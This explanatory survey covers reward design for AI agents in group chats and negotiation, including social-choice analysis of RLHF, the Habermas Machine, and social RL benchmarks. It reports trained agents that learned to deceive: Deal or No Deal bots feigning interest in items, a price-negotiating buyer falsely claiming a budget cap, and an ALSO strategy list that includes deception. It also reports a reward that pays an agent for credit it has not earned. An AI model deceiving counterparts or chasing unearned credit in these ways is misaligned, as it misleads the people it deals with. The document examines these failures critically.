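The messages that members rate highly may not be the best ones for the group, but the agent has to learn from a single number. A composite reward is a formula that combines both kinds of feedback into that number, and the choice of formula can change what the agent learns to say.

Suppose Tom's chapter is late and the students' agent has two possible replies. Reply A is a joke about Tom that the other four students would love. Reply B is a plain list of the remaining work. Assume for now that the agent knows how everyone would rate each reply, from −1 to 1, and how civil the discussion after it would be, from 0 to 1.

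| Reply | Marit | Joost | Leila | Ife | Tom | Mean rating | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

### Four ways to combine the scores

The simplest composite reward is a weighted sum:

R = (1 − λ) × mean user rating + λ × community outcome

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the community outcome here is civility. Reply A earns a reward of 0.6 − 0.2λ and reply B earns 0.3 + 0.5λ, so B earns more once λ exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Meta's chatbot experiment also used a weighted sum, combining hearts, helpfulness and safety.

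A weight's effect depends on the scales it applies to. If the operator converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, nobody's opinion would change, but the means would become 0.8 and 0.65, and B would win once λ exceeded about 0.27.

A second option is a constraint. The operator sets a civility floor, say 0.6, and looks for the highest mean rating among replies that meet it. Only B qualifies. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains chatbots in a similar way, by maximising helpfulness while keeping the expected harm below a limit. The training turns the limit into a penalty whose weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes as training proceeds. For the civility floor, the agent would maximise:

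L = mean user rating + μ × (civility − 0.6), with μ ≥ 0

After each batch of replies, the system updates the multiplier μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (0.6 − average civility))

Here η is the step size. Suppose μ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent sends only reply A. Civility is 0.2 below the floor, so each update adds 0.1 to μ. The two replies score equally when μ is 0.75, and after the eighth update B scores higher. A multiplier of 0.75 gives the same trade-off as λ = 0.43 in the weighted sum, because 0.43/0.57 is about 0.75. With a constraint, however, the operator chooses an acceptable level of civility and training finds the weight. *Safe RLHF* argues that a fixed weight risks overemphasising one goal at the expense of the other.

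The constraint in *Safe RLHF* applies to average civility across replies. If the agent sent A and B equally often, average civility would be exactly 0.6, which meets the floor, and the mean rating would be 0.45, higher than B's 0.3. But the agent would still mock Tom in half its messages. To prevent this, the operator would have to apply the floor to each reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability.

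A third rule uses only the rating of the least satisfied member:

R = minᵢ rᵢ

Reply A scores −1 and reply B scores 0.1, so B wins. The rule protects Tom but also gives him a veto. If he rated every message −1, the reward would always be −1 and the agent would learn nothing from the other four. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the rule to groups of people with similar preferences instead of to individuals, which makes it harder for one person to block everything:

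max over π of [ min over u of F_u(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref) ]

F_u(π) is the average reward that policy π earns from group u. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, π_ref.

The operator could also hold a vote. Four of the five students prefer A, so A wins by majority. A vote ignores how strongly people feel, which is bad for Tom here, but it also prevents anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating. With a mean rating, any student could pull the result their way by rating every message they dislike −1.

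### When one member never rates

These calculations assumed that all five students give ratings. Suppose Tom has muted the chat and never rates anything. The mean rating becomes 1 for A and 0.35 for B, and the weighted sum is higher for B only when λ exceeds about 0.62. Counting Tom's silence as a rating of 0 lowers the threshold to about 0.57, still well above the 0.43 it would be if he had rated both.

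| Rule | With Tom's ratings | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | B | A |
| Civility floor of 0.6 for each reply | B | B |
| Worst-off member | B | A |
| Majority vote | A | A |

The worst-off rule doesn't protect Tom because it covers only people who gave ratings. The civility floor still works because the agent can measure civility without asking him, although the discussion may look more civil than it should if he has left.

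More ratings from the same four people would not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise points out that a model trained on the pooled judgements of paid raters doesn't learn society's preferences if the raters don't represent society.

If Tom rated one message in four and everyone else rated all of them, the operator could count each of his ratings four times. This corrects the average only if he is equally likely to rate messages he likes and messages he dislikes. If he rates only when annoyed, the correction exaggerates his annoyance. If he never rates, the operator has no ratings to multiply and has to ask him what he thinks or guess.

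Guessing is risky because people rarely correct a guess. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied this on *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents represent absent users in discussions. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them and ranks proposed group statements. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. Users can edit anything their agent has written, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent, only 8 ever revised one.

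The other 83 were not necessarily satisfied. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own assumptions may have replaced the information it had about the users, though their data can't confirm or rule this out.

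### Why no way of counting is neutral

An operator might hope to avoid choosing a rule by training a reward model on everyone's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually does this. People choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. It typically uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

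If response y scores one point higher than response z, the predicted chance that a person will prefer y is 73%. Each response gets only one score even when people disagree, so fitting the scores also determines whose preference prevails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot".

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the voting rule behind this ballot in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, or how often people prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative. If developers first replace people's choices with the majority's choice for each pair, as many do, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win.

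The two rules can give different results. Suppose three students prefer a public reminder and two prefer a private one, so the public reminder wins under both rules. The agent then adds a clumsier version of the private reminder, which everyone ranks just below the original.

| Students | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Public | Private | Clumsy private |
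| Two | Private | Clumsy private | Public |

A Borda count gives a response one point each time a student ranks it above another response. The public reminder gets 6 points, the private one 7 and the clumsy one 2, so the private reminder now wins. Under the Copeland rule the public reminder still wins, because it beats each alternative by three votes to two. The Borda count here favors a compromise that nobody ranks last over the response most students want.

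The clumsy copy changed the Borda result even though nobody changed their mind about the first two reminders. Halpern and colleagues warn that this effect can distort a reward model, because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close copies, but the operator must then decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

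The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, not let one person dictate the result, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The Borda count breaks the last condition in the reminder example. Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. If Marit ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Joost ranks them Y, Z, X, and Leila ranks them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

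Arrow's theorem concerns complete rankings of a fixed set of options, while a language model can write an unlimited number of responses and people compare only a few. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a warning against applying voting theorems directly to RLHF, partly because the policy keeps changing. A real reward model can also introduce new failures because it scores every response with the same weights, so a change that improves one comparison can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can therefore give a response that everyone prefers a lower score than the alternative.

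Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a rule based on products favours the first, whose value is spread more equally. One comparison per person isn't enough to determine which response such a rule should choose, but two are enough under some conditions.

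### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a tested system from Google DeepMind, predicts individual preferences and uses an explicit voting rule to combine them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

In the main procedure, about five people privately write their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which picks the draft that beats every other head to head, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the drafts. Under this method, close copies of a draft do not split the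 vote.

Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, write private critiques of the winning draft, and rank a set of revised statements. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

An earlier version combined predicted scores using formulas ranging from the average to the score of the least satisfied person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, objects to these formulas, as Shelton does, because one person's strength of feeling may not be comparable with another's. The essay also reports that when researchers tested the system's parts separately, the simulated election contributed most to its success.

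The study had 5,734 participants. In 75 groups, a participant trained to act as mediator wrote statements in competition with the machine and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

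The system also increased group agreement, although it had not been trained to do so. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of members for and against a position, rose by about eight points after people used the system. In the first of three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come more from the private mediation process than from anything specific to AI.

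People holding the minority view made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones in roughly two-thirds of cases, so giving the minority more weight did not reduce general support for the statements.

Critics object to treating agreement as the goal. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Henrik Skaug Sætra points out in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. These are reasonable objections to using the system in place of a real discussion, and they matter even more in the students'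 project because the five have to keep working together after they agree on a sentence.

Participants may also accept a statement because they think a machine is neutral. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that trust in the system may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. The later essay warns that the model's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so an equal vote could still misrepresent them.

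A later paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), applies fairness rules while a statement is being written, instead of holding a vote on finished drafts. Low and colleagues used the Schulze method on Habermolt and compared its winning statements with those from nine other methods. LLM judges rated the Schulze winners most representative but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the users less well. Li and colleagues had warned of similar blandness in notes from a model trained on the bridging score.

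The Habermas Machine's models were trained between rounds of human data collection and do not learn during a discussion. The system also had complete opinions from everyone in a group, whereas a forum agent would have to predict the preferences of people who have written very little.

### Training with people who disagree

Most RLHF still combines differing preferences into one score, which hides disagreement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that developers rarely use explicit voting rules in RLHF. Strong optimisation can make the problem worse, because a small difference in the learned scores can shift most of the policy's probability to the majority's favourite answer. Halpern and colleagues call this effect preference collapse.

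One alternative is to keep several reward models, each for people with similar preferences. The operator can then show several answers, choose the one that suits a particular user, or sample from the different policies over time. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single score with comparisons between answers. It trains a policy so that people prefer its answers to any other policy's at least half the time on average. For the three plans X, Y and Z, the solution is to choose each a third of the time.

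Everyone in the students' chat reads the same message, so personal models alone don't determine what the agent should write. The agent could alternate between members' preferences, as Cobot in effect did by mixing the separate policies it had learned for the users present. This works for harmless differences of taste, but Tom would not consider it fair to be mocked every other evening.

### Crediting the agent for the group's result

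The community part of the reward has another problem, because the agent shares responsibility for the outcome with everyone else. If the students are in a good mood, civility will be high whatever the agent writes. A difference reward subtracts an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's message:

D = outcome with the message − estimated outcome without it

Suppose the discussion about Tom's chapter would have had a civility of 0.7 if the agent had said nothing. Reply B then earns 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and reply A earns 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Subtracting the same amount from both replies doesn't change which one scores higher, but it stops the agent from earning credit for the students' good mood.

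Difference rewards can still mislead when contributions overlap. If the agent and Marit both remind Joost to upload his data and either reminder would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each earns 0. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. The agent and Marit would each get half the credit.

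*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, explains that computing a difference reward requires either rerunning the situation or modelling it. Rerunning is possible when every participant is a program. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) observes that in some teams of LLM agents the recorded text contains the whole state, so researchers can restart from any point with one message changed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained pairs of agents on maths problems by comparing their joint result with the result without one of the agents. This often improved performance, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

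The comparison can also apply to individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method called C3 that removes or replaces one message and estimates how the result would change. It needs more computation as the number of messages grows. A rerun can also differ by chance, so *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random numbers in both versions. This works only when the tools give the same results each time or the system has stored them, and it can't control for changes in the mood of a person like Tom.

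In a real group, the agent could instead stay silent on a random 10% of the occasions when it would normally post. Over 420 planned messages, this would give 42 silent occasions to compare with 378 messages. If civility typically varied by 0.2 from one occasion to the next, and the occasions were independent, the estimated average effect would have a margin of error of about 0.06. This comparison could show whether the agent's messages help on average, but not which of the 378 helped. A model could estimate the effect of each message, but one trained only on groups where the agent always spoke would have no examples of silence.

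### Reactions in seconds, results in weeks

Tom may react to a message within seconds, while the teacher's grade arrives after six weeks. If the agent updated itself every five hours, as Composer did, it would go through about 200 versions before the grade arrived. The grade would then reflect the behavior of many earlier versions, most of them quite different from the current one.

Frequent reactions can also outweigh a rare outcome. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a positive reaction and a perfect grade each count as 1. If the agent adds up its rewards over the project, 21 positive reactions contribute 10.5 and the grade contributes 0.5. The operator intended equal weight, but the reactions count 21 times as much. Averaging the reactions before adding the grade would restore the intended balance, though the agent would still have to wait for the grade.

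To provide earlier feedback, the operator could train a model to forecast the final result and reward changes in the forecast:

reward for a step = forecast after the step − forecast before it

If a reminder leads Joost to upload his data and the forecast chance of finishing on time rises from 0.5 to 0.6, that step earns 0.1. When the project ends, the forecast becomes 1 for success or 0 for failure. The forecasts in between cancel when the steps are added up, so a successful project that began at 0.5 earns 0.5 in total. The agent gets feedback along the way without earning extra for a temporary rise. It would still need a difference reward to find out whether Joost would have uploaded the data anyway.

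A forecast of this kind has to come from many earlier projects, which could also help the operator set the weights. The agent would learn from reactions during each project, and the operator would change λ or the civility floor between projects if too many groups finished late or quarrelled. The students whose project revealed the problem would not benefit, because they would already have handed in their report.

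## What has training achieved in negotiation, games and simulated social scenes?

When programs play every part in a conversation, researchers can run it thousands of times. Agents trained this way have become better at bargaining and at reaching their goals in simulated social scenes. Tests with people are much rarer. In one of the earliest, training raised an agent's score against a program but lowered it against people.

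### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained a small neural network to negotiate in English. Two parties had to divide five to seven items, such as a book, two hats and three balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each party, but each knew only its own values for the items. If they failed to agree, both scored 0.

The network first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between paid workers. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it practise against a copy of itself, using a policy gradient with this reward for each word:

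R = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score in the negotiation, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. With γ at 0.95, a word 20 places before the end gets about 36% of the last word's weight.

This reward depends only on the deal, so it does nothing to keep the messages in ordinary English. When both copies learned at once, their language drifted from how people write. The researchers limited the drift by freezing the partner and adding one round of imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates. The counterspeech study's penalty for moving too far from the original model had a similar purpose.

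Lewis and colleagues also tried a planning method called rollouts. Before each turn, the agent drafted 10 messages, simulated five endings for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The table shows how each version did against the imitation model and against people. A failed negotiation scores 0.

| Agent | Score against the model | Deals with the model | Score against people | Deals with people |
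|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. In the deals it closed with people, the trained agent scored slightly higher than the imitator (6.4 against 6.2), but it closed fewer deals. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people preferred to leave with nothing. The simulated partner rarely walked away, so the agent had not learned in training that a partner could.

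The version with both methods outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2. But the two sides together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people negotiated with the imitator. In a group project, the lower combined score would matter more than which side scored higher.

The agents also learned to mislead. In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the hats asked for everything except the ball. It then conceded the books, which were worth nothing to it, and took both hats for a perfect score of 10. Agents sometimes said "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Nobody had programmed the agents to feign interest in items. The reward counted only points, so training reinforced misleading messages that worked just as it reinforced honest ones.

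### Diplomacy and the search for an imposter

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once, so they depend on promises that nobody has to keep. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, an agent that plays the game. Unlike the earlier bargaining agent, which used one network both to decide what to demand and to phrase it, Cicero combined a language model with separate planning and reinforcement learning algorithms. It used its conversations to infer what the other players believed and intended, and wrote messages that supported its own plans. For example, if a plan depended on France staying out of a region, Cicero could propose a truce there.

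Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results are much better evidence than results from a simulation, because the other players were people with their own aims.

An agent with strong tactics can win at Diplomacy even if its messages persuade nobody, so rewarding it for winning may teach it little about working with others. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most games but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists several skills that mastery would require, including keeping words and actions consistent.

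A reward can also target the messages agents send. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a game based on *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify an imposter. The agents learn to listen by predicting who the imposter is from what they have seen and heard. They learn to speak through a reward based on how much a message changes the other living crewmates' beliefs about the true imposter. For example, a message increases the speaker's reward if it raises the probability one listener assigns to the true imposter from 0.3 to 0.5.

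Like the forecast rewards in the previous section, this reward gives credit for a message straight away. But computing it requires knowing who the imposter is and querying every player's beliefs. In the students' chat, nobody may know whether a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor, and asking all five for a probability after each message would soon stop the discussion. The reward also doesn't require honesty, since a crewmate who invents a sighting of the imposter earns credit if the accusation happens to be right and the others believe it.

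### Recent price negotiators

The newest negotiation studies start from LLMs, which already write fluently, and train them on rewards that a program can calculate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer had a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. For a deal at price P, the buyer's reward was:

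R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the budget is $50, the cost $30 and the price $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. Failing to reach a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the budget is below the cost, every deal loses money, so the best choice is to walk away. The software stopped the seller from accepting less than its cost, so that the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

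The buyer changed its approach several times over 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with very low offers, but by round 12 they were so low that deals were becoming rare. From round 20 it opened a little higher, and deals became more common again. After round 30 its opening offers fell again, but it now kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90% of deals. With a budget of $56 for one product, it opened at $10 and later claimed it could go no higher than $30, and the seller accepted. The claim was false, though Liu and colleagues present this as persuasion. The reward encouraged it, just as the 2017 reward had encouraged feigned interest.

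On 128 products outside the training set, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77. GPT-5.4, the best untrained model in the comparison, earned 0.40. Both closed about 92% of deals, so the trained buyer's advantage came from lower prices.

When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. The trained buyer reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. The paper also reports 0.41 as the trained buyer's average share of the bargaining range in completed deals. The reward and the share can't both be 0.41 if the quarter of negotiations without a deal earned nothing. If the share is correct, the reward should be about 0.31, which would still beat GPT-5.4.

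The researchers also tested sellers who begged, insulted the buyer or refused almost every offer, and the trained buyer did best against all three. Against the begging seller it earned 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Ignoring a plea is useful when it is a tactic. But if Leila were ill and asked the students' agent for two more days, this training might lead the agent to treat her request as a bargaining move.

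*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once using a limited number of messages. Models without this training tended to concentrate on whoever had made the highest bid so far, even if someone else might have paid more. The trained seller learned to sound out the other buyers, and it earned substantially more than leading commercial models. Its strategy also worked on buyers with new negotiating styles and budgets. The students' agent must also decide whom to approach next, but it shouldn't drop the four students who have less to offer.

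### Everyday scenes with private goals

Most group conversations don't involve a price that can be measured. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced a simulated setting for everyday social situations. In each episode, LLMs or people are given a scenario and play characters with their own backgrounds and goals. For instance, one flatmate might want to turn the heating down while the other wants to stay warm.

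*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) explains that the goals are private and that the characters can speak, gesture or act. Afterwards a judge model, originally GPT-4, rates each character on seven dimensions:

- whether it achieved its goal
- whether it behaved believably
- what happened to the relationship
- what it learned
- whether it kept its secrets
- whether it followed social rules
- whether it gained materially

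The overall score is the average of the seven scores. According to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), goal completion ranges from 0 to 10 and social rules from −10 to 0. A character that fully achieves its goal by breaking the rules as badly as possible therefore scores 10 and −10, which add up to zero.

Researchers built this judge to evaluate agents, but *SOTOPIA-π* also used its ratings to train them. A single rating at the end doesn't show which remark helped, so *Sotopia-RL* (2025) gives each utterance its own reward. The reward is a weighted sum that includes scores for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, because both can help the character reach its goal. If the first flatmate asks why the other feels cold, the question doesn't itself lower the heating bill, but the answer may reveal that a window won't close.

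### How SocialRL scores a conversation

A remark can be good in itself and still lead the conversation the wrong way. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that Sotopia-RL misses this because it optimises each utterance separately. SocialRL's method scores every utterance but trains on whole dialogues.

After each utterance, a reward model scores it on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the reward model looks for |
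|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Progress towards the character's own goal |
| Strategic positioning | A tactic that suits the moment, such as making an offer or holding firm |
| Relational attunement | Care for the other person's feelings and dignity |
| Persona consistency | Behaviour that fits the character |
| Contextual coherence | A reply that follows from the conversation |
| Turn quality | A natural, concise message that doesn't stall |

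For each dimension, the reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that moment in the conversation. The score is the share of criteria that the utterance meets. The same model then classifies the conversation as early, middle or late and sets the weights for the dimensions. Coherence, persona and rapport get the most weight early on. The goal and the strategy get more weight in the middle, and in the final stage the weights balance a clear conclusion with the relationship. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 0.5.

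The process reward is the weighted sum of the six scores. The full reward for turn t is:

R_t = 0.3 × process reward_t, before the last turn

R_T = 0.3 × process reward_T + outcome reward, at the last turn

Suppose the students' agent writes "Joost, send me the data tonight." The message meets all the criteria for goal advancement, half of those for strategy, a quarter of those for relational attunement, and all the remaining criteria. Wang and colleagues compare their method with fixed schedules, one of which lowers the weight on relational attunement from 0.30 early to 0.10 late. Under that schedule, the message gets a process reward of about 0.73 at the start and 0.80 near the end. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the difference to about 0.02, so the timing of a blunt message matters less than the change in weights suggests.

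The process rewards can also outweigh the outcome. If every turn has a process reward of 0.8 and success counts as 1, ten turns add 2.4 after weighting, which is more than success adds. A dialogue can end as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so success on turn 5 would earn 2.2 in total, compared with 3.4 on turn 10. SocialRL discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn, but the slower conversation still earns more, at about 2.6 against 1.9. The criteria for turn quality penalise needless stalling, which should limit this incentive as long as the reward model detects the stalling.

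### How a late success changes an early message

SocialRL uses PPO. If V is the critic's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, the surprise at turn t is:

δ_t = R_t + 0.95 × V(after the turn) − V(before the turn)

Suppose the critic expects 1.0 before a message, the message earns 0.2, and the critic expects 1.3 afterwards. The surprise is 0.2 + 0.95 × 1.3 − 1.0, or about 0.44. The message's advantage then adds later surprises with decreasing weight:

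A_t = δ_t + 0.9025δ_{t+1} + 0.9025²δ_{t+2} + …

An unexpected agreement five turns later still counts for about 60% of its value. Every token in the message shares the same advantage, so training makes the whole message more or less likely.

GRPO's group average would be the same whether the two characters are close to agreement or quarrelling, while PPO's critic can predict different results in each case. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and the same reward design. With GPT-5.5 as its partner, the model reached its goal in 52.5% of scenes before training, 53.4% after GRPO and 63.3% after PPO.

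### What SocialRL gained

Wang and colleagues trained four small open models and tested each with four partner models. The table shows the results on 259 unseen scenes from SOTOPIA-π, averaged over the partners. Relationship change is the judge's estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1, of how the other character's liking for the agent changed.

| Model | Goal before | Goal after | Relationship before | Relationship after |
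|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 52.3% | 0.311 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.4% | 59.6% | 0.239 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% | 52.3% | −0.093 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 69.0% | – | 0.388 | – |

All four models improved on both measures, but the best of them still scored 9.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 on goal achievement. Across SOTOPIA-π and three other sets of scenes, goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points, which the researchers calculated by converting scores out of 10 into percentages. Gemma gained about 17.6 points and LLaMA only 3.6, and without Gemma the average would be about 6.4.

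The average gain across the four models also disappeared in the hardest test, which used 14 difficult scenes with GPT-5.5 as the partner. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's goal score rose from 4.18 to 5.54 out of 10 and LLaMA's hardly changed, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22. Fourteen scenes are too few to show that training made Qwen3-8B and Gemma worse, but the results are no evidence that its benefits carry over to difficult conversations with a capable partner.

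Wang and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL's method on the same data. This raised the model's goal achievement on SOTOPIA-π from 42.3% to 48.6% but lowered its relationship score from 0.311 to 0.260, while SocialRL raised both.

Further tests with GPT-5.5 as the partner suggest that the process rewards mattered most. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal in 53.2% of scenes, barely more than before training. Removing only relational attunement lowered goal achievement by just 1.5 points but reduced the relationship score from 0.516 to 0.401, so an agent can get better at reaching its goals without getting much better at maintaining relationships. Changing the weights during the conversation gave a goal achievement rate of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best fixed weights.

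One scene shows what the judge counts as success. Ethan wants his friend Benjamin to play faster at a board game without offending him. With the untrained model as Ethan, Benjamin offers to limit himself to one minute per turn. The game speeds up, but Ethan scores 0 because the solution wasn't his. With the trained model, Benjamin suggests that someone call a timer if he stalls again, Ethan proposes setting one for his next turn, and they agree on 90 seconds. Ethan scores 1. The relationship score is +0.6 in both versions.

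The other players might have been equally happy with either result, but SocialRL rewards an agent for reaching its own goal through its own actions. In the students' chat, a reward like Ethan's would encourage the agent to ask Joost for data he was about to upload anyway, so that it would get credit for the upload.

### Choosing a strategy without changing the model

A deployed agent may not be able to retrain its model after every conversation. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and uses a bandit to choose a strategy for each turn. Each strategy is a written instruction, such as to cooperate, compete, bargain rationally or deceive. The system adds the chosen instruction to the character's description, and the LLM writes the message.

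The probability of choosing strategy k depends on its accumulated score S_k:

π_k = exp(ηS_k) / Σⱼ exp(ηSⱼ)

η controls how strongly the system favours high scores. With η at 1 and only two strategies, scored 2 and 1, the system chooses them with probabilities of 73% and 27%. Some randomness is useful because a partner could learn to exploit a predictable agent. It also lets the system keep testing strategies that may work better as the partner changes.

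ALSO trains a small network to estimate the reward of every strategy from its wording and the conversation so far. An LLM judge supplies the reward after each turn. If an offer to compromise goes well, the network can also raise its estimate for similar, untried strategies, whereas an ordinary bandit learns only about the option it has just tried.

Li and colleagues report improvements on SOTOPIA of 16.6% overall and 83.8% in relationship outcomes. These are relative figures, unlike SocialRL's percentage points, and a low starting score can make them look large. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.92 on a scale from −5 to 5 would be an 84% improvement. Li and colleagues borrow their method, ALSO, from a field in which researchers prove limits on how much a learner can lose to a changing opponent, but they don't claim such a guarantee for ALSO.

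ALSO's list of strategies is easy to inspect. An operator who doesn't want an agent to deceive people can delete the instruction to do so, which is much simpler than removing a learned habit from a model's weights. But the model could still deceive people under another instruction, and the judge might still reward it for that.

### A community made of models

*Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) came closer to a forum than two-character scenes do. It simulated an online community in which agents could post, comment, send direct messages or do nothing. They also liked or disliked one another's public messages and remembered earlier conversations. After each round, agents updated the strength of their ties and saw their reward, and in some runs a "coach" gave them a tip. The agents learned only through in-context adaptation.

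Different agents had different rewards, based on why people use social media. An agent that wanted to present itself to others received:

R = (1 − β) × (posts / actions) + β × F

F = ½ × (1 + tanh((likes − dislikes) / (posts × other agents)))

F measures the audience's response. It is 0.5 if nobody reacts and about 0.88 if everyone likes every post. The parameter β sets the balance between posting often and being liked.

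If β is 0.5 and each of ten agents takes four actions in a round, an agent that posts four times and gets no reaction earns 0.75. An agent that posts once, gets approval from all nine others, and then writes three comments earns only about 0.57. The formula would encourage spam if it were used as the reward for a helpful forum agent, though it may describe some users' motives well.

Schneider and colleagues report that coached agents formed stable ties and that the resulting networks shared properties with real online communities. This could help researchers test moderation rules before using them on people. But many processes can produce similar networks, so the resemblance doesn't show that individual agents react to messages as real members would.

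### When models stand in for people

Language models played every other participant in the simulated community and in the tests of SocialRL and the price-negotiating buyer. This makes training cheap but limits what the agents can learn. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the most aggressive agent reached a deal in 94% of negotiations with the simulated partner but only 57% with people. Today's models imitate people far better than that study's network did, but none of the newer studies repeats the comparison, so nobody knows how much of the gap remains.

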